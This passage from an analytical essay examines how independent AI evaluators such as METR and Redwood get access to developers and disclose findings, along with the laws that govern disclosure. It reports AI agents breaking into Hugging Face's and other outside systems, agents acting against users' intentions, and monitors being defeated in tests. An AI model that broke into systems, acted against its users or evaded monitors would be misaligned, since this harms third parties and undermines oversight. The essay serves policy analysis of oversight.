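Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR can publish on Anthropic's practices as well as its models. An evaluator limited to one question may notice a problem elsewhere but lack the access to investigate it. Enron's rating agencies failed to warn mainly because they had not formed a serious concern. A narrow scope could also keep an evaluator from forming one and giving a warning, even if nobody censors it.

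### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and that other material, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents deep access as the alternative to publishing everything, with evaluators studying the private information and then sharing their evidence and reasoning about the risks.

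Evaluators also work for several competing companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR for this reason, although it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR's team has signed binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

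Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents are a better argument for strict rules on storing data than for control over reports, since a developer can impose such rules without controlling what evaluators report.

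There is also a safety argument for protecting trade secrets. If an evaluator explained exactly how AI was speeding up one company's research, other companies could copy it, and the AI race would accelerate. But the same details are often the best evidence of how serious the risk is. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner can keep a worrying finding secret and still be effective, because the regulator can order the bank to change. METR has no such power behind it, so secrecy weakens it much more.

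### How redactions weaken a warning

A developer can let an evaluator publish its conclusions but redact the evidence for them. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

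Readers of such a report have to trust METR's judgment. Investors likewise trust an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers, but auditors follow common standards, and in many countries a regulator can inspect the papers. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field isn't ready for this kind of trust. She says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. If she is right, redaction also slows the development of methods that would make evaluators' conclusions easier to trust.

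The right to disclose redactions helps readers judge a system even when they don't know what was removed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of systems have a serious problem, and that a developer redacts important evidence from 60% of the reports on those systems and 30% of the rest. A reader who knows only whether such a redaction occurred should put the chance of a serious problem at 33% if it did and 12.5% if it didn't. If evaluators can't disclose redactions, the reader's estimate stays at 20% in both cases, and the developer can redact without raising suspicion.

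If the developer redacts equally often in both kinds of report, readers can't infer anything about danger from a disclosed redaction, but they do learn that the published evidence is incomplete. The disclosure is more useful if the evaluator can also give an opinion on the redaction. In a March review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons given. Anthropic's current terms still let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

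When a developer withholds evidence, the evaluator also has to decide what to assume about it. According to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, making a best guess gives a developer with something bad to hide a reason to hide it. Assuming the worst removes that reason, but the resulting assessments may be wrong, and the developer can easily dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the scores less credible. As a compromise, an evaluator could publish its best guess and, separately, the worst case that the missing evidence would allow.

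Some terms affect a warning's timing as well as its strength. An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier has to wait for approval. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's embedded evaluators can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. A slow review would therefore delay them too. Apollo plans one report on training and another on testing, internal use, and whether monitoring would detect subversion, so an early finding may have to wait until the rest of its report is ready.

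According to Mowshowitz, Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one was dangerous, it could tell OpenAI, but the public might not learn of the danger until a similar model was released, if at all. Companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them, so this restriction covers the models for which an early warning would be most valuable.

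Separating teams to protect secrets can also keep them from becoming confident enough to publish a warning. In the earlier example of evaluators whose evidence is right 80% of the time, one team that finds signs of a serious flaw should put its probability at 31%. If two teams independently find signs in the same model and compare notes, they should put it at 64%. Teams that can't compare notes both stay at 31%, which may not be enough for either to publish. However, readers can give more weight to agreement between separated teams, because neither could have copied the other.

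### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, but OpenAI controls many of these conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff at all. OpenAI answered that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

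Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can independently establish it. The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can look for proof in any records it can access from that week. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it, which might expose the engineer. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused an attestation, but readers won't learn that the dispute was about a monitor. A careful engineer would foresee this and might not mention the monitor at all.

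Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, which gave its employees another reason for caution. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing.

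Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak believed he was really fired for raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In a joint letter, the three warned that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

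OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

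OpenAI hasn't published the evidence that would show whether the firings were justified. Even if they were, an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the easiest way to stay safe is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic has done something similar by letting its employees share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

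### Whether access works like a fee

Critics of AI evaluators often compare them to auditors who keep quiet to keep a client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Some evaluators depend financially on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

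OpenAI offers all its outside evaluators payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the money. But they still know that a developer can choose someone else next time, and that prospect mattered more than payment in Pensamiento and Valdés's experiments.

METR does not depend on fees from the developers it evaluates. It says its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that it earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. With the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August, METR could probably survive being shut out by every frontier developer for some time. Unlike Arthur Andersen's partners, who had to consider what losing Enron would do to their income, METR's staff don't have to worry that losing access to a developer will reduce theirs.

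Redwood Research says it too could survive if developers refused to deal with it officially. When a reader of Shlegeris's post compared evaluators' position to Andersen's, Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning but said it mostly didn't apply to Redwood. He said such a refusal would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". This is believable, since much of Redwood's research doesn't require inside access. So the comparison with fees fails for Redwood if it means that an evaluator softens its reports to stay in business.

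But METR and Redwood acknowledged another kind of pressure when they reported on the Hugging Face incident. They stood by their findings, but said their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after future serious incidents. Neither donations nor Redwood's independence removes that concern.

This makes access a harder problem than fees in one respect. An auditor who softens a report to keep a fee is acting selfishly and probably knows it, while an evaluator can soften one to keep access for the public's benefit. Suppose a blunt report does 5 units more good than a gentle one, but raises the chance that developers refuse the next investigation from 10% to 30%. If that investigation would do 20 units of good, the expected loss from bluntness is 4 units, so the evaluator should be blunt.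 If it would do 40, the expected loss is 8, and the gentle report looks better. The more valuable an evaluator believes its future work to be, the more reason it has to soften its current report, and evaluators, like most people, may overrate their own work.

Developers also depend on evaluators, because both companies have publicly promised independent evaluation and few groups' approval would convince anyone. Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with it. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and OpenAI agreed to let it study a single training run. There is no evidence that OpenAI was punishing METR, and a first assessment might well start small. But a developer that wanted to punish an evaluator could offer it a narrower assignment next time instead of cutting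 it off, and still announce a partnership.

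## What AI evaluators have disclosed, and how soon

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Together, the reviews show one evaluator's verdicts on the same developer over time. The table also includes two other METR publications: the Frontier Risk Report, which covers four developers, and an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

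| Published | What METR assessed | Verdict | Material withheld | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk of catastrophic sabotage "is low" | Details of training and research in Anthropic's report | Revised its report before publication |
| March 12, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk "very low but not negligible", but several supporting claims "weak" | Five passages of Anthropic's report | Sent METR a revised report |
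| May 8, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Risk from automated research "very low", but the evidence for this "inadequate" | Internal tests and survey data behind Anthropic's report | METR expected a revision |
| May 2026 | AI agents inside four companies, February 16 to March 16 | Agents plausibly had "means", "motive" and "opportunity" for small rogue deployments | Which company some findings came from | Approved the private evidence METR could cite |
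| October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's models in July | Risk low, but Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | Nothing from METR's review | Gave feedback that led to minor changes |
| November 5, 2026 | Anthropic's models on July 15 | Risks "were low", but "plausible" that the models had crossed an early warning threshold | Some non-public information | Said that many of METR's conclusions matched its own |
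| November 5, 2026 | AI research at Anthropic, August 12 to October 29 | Models improving at "around twice the rate" of earlier years | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold |

### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

In all five reviews, METR accepted that the risk was low or very low, but most of the useful information is in its objections to Anthropic's reasoning.

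METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades the quality of the reasoning and the evidence for each major claim, and states separately whether METR agrees with the claim. "Sufficient" means that METR found at most minor problems. "Non-critical" means that it found at least one significant problem that didn't much affect the main conclusion, and "critical" means that it found a problem severe enough to make it disagree with that conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic's main claim, that Claude Opus 4 added very little to the risk of catastrophe, but graded both the reasoning and the evidence for it "non-critical". METR only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

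In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but objected to Anthropic's argument more than it had before. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important area of research.

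In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes again agreed that the risk was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on limited capabilities becomes less reliable as models get stronger, even if nobody withdraws it.

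Such verdicts resemble a credit watch, which also signals doubt without changing the rating. But agencies normally resolve a watch within months, while METR's objections have no deadline, and its summaries don't specify what finding would change "low" to a worse verdict. Readers can't look up how often such objections prove right, whereas Moody's record shows that most of its negative watches ended in a downgrade. Someone who read only METR's conclusions would have seen five reassuring verdicts in a row and missed its objections, much as investors who looked only at Enron's long-term rating missed the agencies' warnings.

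In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but objected, among other things, that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that such acceleration was probably happening at Anthropic. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

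### How old the findings were

METR published most of these verdicts well after the models were in use. The March review appeared 29 days after the date of the risk report it assessed. The October and November reviews came 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its August risk report, and both covered the models Anthropic had in July. By November 5, that information was 113 days old. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made about as much progress in those 113 days as it used to make in seven months.

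Waiting gave METR better evidence. METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It relied on a similar point in May. With the same documents, its reviewers would presumably have sounded more worried before the release, when a warning could still have affected it. Outsiders can also learn little from uneventful public use about models that a developer only uses internally, because they might not hear of an incident involving one.

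METR tests some models before release, and it published summaries of these tests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26 and for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

METR and Redwood finished testing OpenAI's monitoring on August 11, and their summary came out 72 days later. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's research and produced a report of about 100 pages, but it published a heavily redacted version only a week after the work ended. Redaction therefore doesn't have to cause a long delay, although Anthropic may have started reviewing drafts before the assessment was over.

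Disclosure is sometimes delayed because nobody has noticed the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30 after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which had happened in January. Anthropic found it in August only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, and published it on September 9, more than seven months after it happened. Preparing for an evaluator's review can therefore speed up disclosure before the evaluator has written anything.

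### What readers see of the drafts

A developer can also correct its report before the evaluator's criticism of it appears. An early draft of METR's October 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues in the draft. Anthropic also followed METR's advice to say more about how it had compared the capabilities of successive models. These changes improved the report, but readers saw only the remaining objections.

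In March and May 2026, METR avoided this by reviewing both the original report and the expected revision, and recommended that readers use its review of the original.

Readers still can't see all the evidence. For the March review, METR received a version of the risk report with five passages missing from the public version, according to METR's full review. The report METR reviewed in May contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey data. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

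Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review. That is good evidence that a developer with a veto will sometimes allow strong criticism to be published. This case can't show how often that happens, because the public might never learn of a review that a developer vetoed.

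### Faster research at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

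METR reached a more worrying conclusion on November 5, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. Scores on a group of standard tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It cautioned that progress might be slower on messier tasks that a computer can't easily grade.

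METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, added that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August risk report, so it could make a comparison that outsiders could not. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

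On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The order of events doesn't prove that METR's report forced Anthropic to make the announcement. Anthropic had already told investors in its previous amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It filed that amendment on November 2, three days before METR published.

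However, the earlier filing doesn't rule out METR's influence either. METR finished its assessment on October 29, and two Anthropic researchers had met with its team frequently during the work. Anthropic therefore probably knew before November 2 roughly what METR would say, and might have changed the filing because of it.

Another possibility is that METR and Anthropic drew similar conclusions from the same data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, who said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that Anthropic had started the project with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He also promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy. Anthropic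 may therefore have been preparing a determination before METR published anything.

The share sale could also explain the timing. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the company's June financial statements would have become too old to use on November 13, so it had to update its filing around then anyway. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the November 10 amendment also set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. A company about to sell shares has a strong legal reason to update its description of risks, whatever an outside evaluator has found.

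Dated drafts of Anthropic's determination, especially any written before METR shared its first results, would help distinguish between these explanations. Without them, the public record shows at most that METR's assessment may have made the announcement earlier or clearer.

Anthropic also didn't concede METR's point about the July models. On November 9, it wrote that even its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Part of the disagreement may be over what "doubling" means. Suppose Anthropic's past rate of progress was 1, its present rate is 2, and AI is responsible for 60% of the increase. Without AI, the present rate would be 1.4. Progress is then twice as fast as it used to be, but only about 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.4). For AI alone to have doubled the rate, it would have to be responsible for the entire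 increase. METR's word "plausible" fits evidence that could support either reading.

Ajeya Cotra of METR was less cautious in a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". Staff who are allowed to speak for themselves can give a stronger warning than their organization is ready to endorse. In the Enron case, an S&P manager's confident remarks instead weakened the warning S&P had just published.

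Readers have little chance of settling the matter. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal, in a summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic is therefore probably not hiding a simple proof, but the redacted evidence may include reasons to doubt METR's estimate as well as to believe it.

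### What investigators could say about the Hugging Face incident

METR published a standard for investigating serious AI incidents on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the cause of the behaviour. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

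METR and Redwood then carried out a narrower investigation. OpenAI initially planned for them to spend two days on its premises. It let them examine activity from July 7 to 13 and answer a list of seven questions. The list didn't include why the agents had acted as they did or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. When the first data turned out to have gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice for more data and experiments.

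METR called the result a "brief independent investigation", and critics objected to the word "independent". One argued that OpenAI was getting credit for openness without submitting to real scrutiny, because it could redact the report and could withhold future access to its models and free use of them. This critic blamed OpenAI's terms and praised the investigators' work. Another objected that the team was too small and that the agents' activity outside the chosen week also needed investigating.

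The investigators had disclosed these limits themselves and stood by their findings. The public learned more from their work than it would have from OpenAI's account alone, and the return visits show that OpenAI didn't hold them to the original plan. But their findings can't show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI had excluded that question.

They also had to rely on OpenAI's technology to read the evidence. The transcripts were so long that analysing them took roughly $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices, which OpenAI covered. The investigators mostly used an OpenAI model for this, and in at least one case its summary made malicious behaviour look less serious than it was. They caught that error and disclosed it. EY's audit of Wirecard had a similar weakness, because EY relied on evidence from the company it was auditing.

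The investigators' most unusual disclosure was that fear of deterring future invitations had influenced the report. This influence is harder for readers to allow for than a known gap, such as a missing week or an unavailable model, because they don't know which sentences the investigators softened or by how much. They know only that any bias probably made the report milder.

An evaluator could separate the people who write a report from those who negotiate access, much as S&P keeps its analysts out of fee negotiations. The writers would still know that future investigations depended on the developer, but they might be less likely to let that affect the report.

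### Naming companies and marking down secrecy

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four developers and documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. But METR didn't always reveal which company a finding came from. Shlegeris describes the report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies.

His explanation is that comparisons make it riskier for companies to share private information. A company that expects to look worse than its rivals may refuse to take part, while one that knows its results will be combined with theirs has less reason to refuse. The disadvantage of combining results is that no single company comes under pressure to improve. If an evaluator reports 40 incidents across four unnamed companies, there could have been 10 at each, or 37 at one and 1 at each of the others. A customer or regulator would respond very differently to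 those two cases.

METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This protects readers against a distorted overall verdict, but reporting on the companies as a group could still conceal problems at one of them.

METR did publish some findings that named a company. On March 26, ten days after the period the report covered, it released the results of a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing the part of an AI model had defeated existing monitors with modest effort, but current models would find this very hard. METR disclosed this specific weakness fairly quickly and made clear that it wasn't an immediate danger.

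Public scorecards, by contrast, don't depend on access from developers, so a developer can't delay them by withholding it. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and the older AI Lab Watch use public evidence to judge developers' present conduct and their preparations for later risks. The nonprofit SaferAI rates how mature developers' risk management is. All three make it easy to compare named companies. Like the unsolicited ratings that credit rating agencies sometimes issue, they need no invitation or approval to publish. But they can't warn of a danger that only insiders know about, so they are likely to be late in the cases where an embedded evaluator would be most useful.

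Evaluators who publish scorecards also have to decide how to treat a company that discloses very little. AI Lab Watch lowered Google's security score for this and lost credibility with some Google staff. Evaluators who instead make a best guess, which sounds fairer, should take into account which companies choose to stay silent.

Suppose four developers deserve security scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, and only they know which is theirs. If all of them stay silent, the best guess for each is the average, 50. The developers with 80 and 60 can do better by disclosing, so they do. The best guess for the remaining two is now 30, so the developer with 40 discloses as well. Everyone can then work out that the last silent developer's score is 20. Economists call this process unravelling. Because of it, a scorer doesn't need to start by assuming the worst about a silent developer, since careful guessing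 leads to the same conclusion.

The process can stop early if disclosure harms the developer, as it could if security details helped attackers. Suppose the harm to each developer is equivalent to losing 15 points. The developer with 80 still discloses. The best guess for the others then falls to 40, so the developer with 60 discloses too. But the developer with 40 would end up with only 25 by disclosing, and it gets 30 by staying silent. It and the developer with 20 therefore both stay silent, and the scorer can't tell them apart.

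If the scorer assumes the worst and gives both 20, the developer with 40 will disclose, because 25 is better than 20. The public learns more, but the developer has to reveal details it may have had good reason to protect. So a scorer should decide whether to mark down secrecy based on what the developer is keeping secret. It can reasonably treat silence about whether an outside audit took place as a bad sign, since a yes or no answer would barely help attackers, but silence about how a company stores its models is much weaker evidence.

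### Whether evaluators wait for one another

METR's reviews, its list of publications and the press coverage of them contain no case of an AI evaluator holding back a concern until another evaluator spoke up. The kind of herding described in the models could therefore happen in AI evaluation, but nobody has documented it there.

This is weak evidence that evaluators don't wait for a peer. An evaluator that did would have little reason to say so, and evaluators rarely publish the dates that would show it.

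AI evaluators have also had few opportunities to wait for others to speak first. Herding requires several evaluators assessing the same thing, and METR's November assessment used data that Anthropic had never given an outside group before. If METR had stayed silent, probably no other evaluator would have reported acceleration on that scale. The field's more immediate problem may be that some concerns depend on a single group to disclose them. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators don't change this much, because each is examining a different question.

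When METR and Redwood examined the same evidence, at Hugging Face and in the test of OpenAI's monitoring, they published together. A joint report gives them much of the protection they would get from waiting, because neither has to go first and both share any blame, but it doesn't necessarily delay publication. However, readers get only one investigation, when two separate ones could have confirmed or contradicted each other.

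## Laws and proposals that would make disclosure come sooner

When METR finds something alarming at a frontier developer, no American law requires it to tell the government, and its contracts largely determine what it can tell the public. By contrast, auditors of listed companies have had to report certain concerns to the securities regulator since 1996 if the company fails to do so.

### The auditor's duty to report illegal acts

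This duty comes from section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* first make auditors look for trouble, since every audit must include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that would materially affect the accounts. An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must then follow a fixed sequence, which CustomsMobile reproduces from the statute:

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
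2. Unless the matter is trivial, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure the board's audit committee knows.
3. If the effect on the accounts is material and nobody takes timely and appropriate action, the auditor reports to the full board. The failure to act must be serious enough to justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.
4. The company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
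5. If the auditor doesn't get the copy in time, it has one more business day to send the SEC its own report, even if it resigns.

So if an auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the SEC should hear from the company by Tuesday or from the auditor by Wednesday. The statute also bars private lawsuits against the auditor over what it writes in its report to the SEC.

But these deadlines start late. No deadline limits how long the auditor can take to go to the board, and the auditor itself judges whether management's response is good enough. An auditor afraid of losing the client can keep investigating or accept a weak remedy. Arthur Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had notified Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts on November 2, 2001. The SEC was already looking into Enron by then, and the company filed for bankruptcy a month later.

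Auditors rarely file Section 10A reports with the SEC. In its *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), the GAO, Congress's audit office, counted six reports by December 1999. The SEC had identified seven more cases in which an auditor might have been required to file one. It cleared four of them and was pursuing the other three.

By the time of GAO's *Review of 10A Reporting* (2003), auditors' reports had named 29 companies. The SEC had brought actions against 8, was still investigating 10 and had closed 11 cases without formal action, some after the company fixed the problem. Excluding the open investigations, 8 of 19 reports led to enforcement. Auditors seem to report only when they are fairly sure, but they give going-concern warnings far more freely.

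The small number of reports has two possible explanations. Boards may fix problems quickly because they know the matter goes to the SEC next, in which case few reports would be a sign that the duty works. Or auditors may avoid reaching the conclusion that would oblige them to file a report. By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors who it said had failed to report when they should have.

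### What AI rules require in December 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search properly and find no qualified evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator and includes any available outside reports in what it sends the EU's AI Office. The evaluator has no duty to contact the office directly.

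The Code also requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access to study models after release, and bars developers from retaliating against these evaluators for publishing if they follow certain rules. One rule is to use the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. These protections limit delays in publishing, but they come too late to affect the release itself.

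California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither requires annual outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Both require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But California's definition of an incident excludes a model deceiving its developer during a test designed to provoke deception. Evaluators find much of what worries them in such tests, so California may not require developers to report even a very alarming result.

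Illinois has enacted a third state law built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also requires developers to have an independent third party audit them every year, the first such state requirement, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start in January 2028, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full reports, while the public gets redacted summaries (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026)). The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less in it.

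The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Each company agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check its controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

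The companies have until December 31, 2026 to form an internal team and hire the outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By January 31, 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditor reports its findings to that committee. Under Section 10A, an auditor also reports to the board, but the company then has only one business day to tell the regulator. The Accord has no step for telling a regulator, and Enron's board did little when Andersen privately warned it about risky accounting.

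The table compares these rules with section 10A and with the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

| Rule | Status | Who chooses the assessor | Who receives a serious concern | Must the assessor report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A | In force | The company's audit committee | Management, the board, then the SEC | Yes, if the company fails to |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | No |
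| California and New York | In force; from January 2027 | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, which reports incidents to the state | No |
| Illinois | Audits from January 2028 | The developer | The developer and the state, through the audit report | Only in the yearly audit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The company | An independent board committee | Only to the company |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Proposed | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The Commerce Department and the developer, at the same time | Yes, within 7 days, or 72 hours if danger is imminent |

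### The FRONTIER Act

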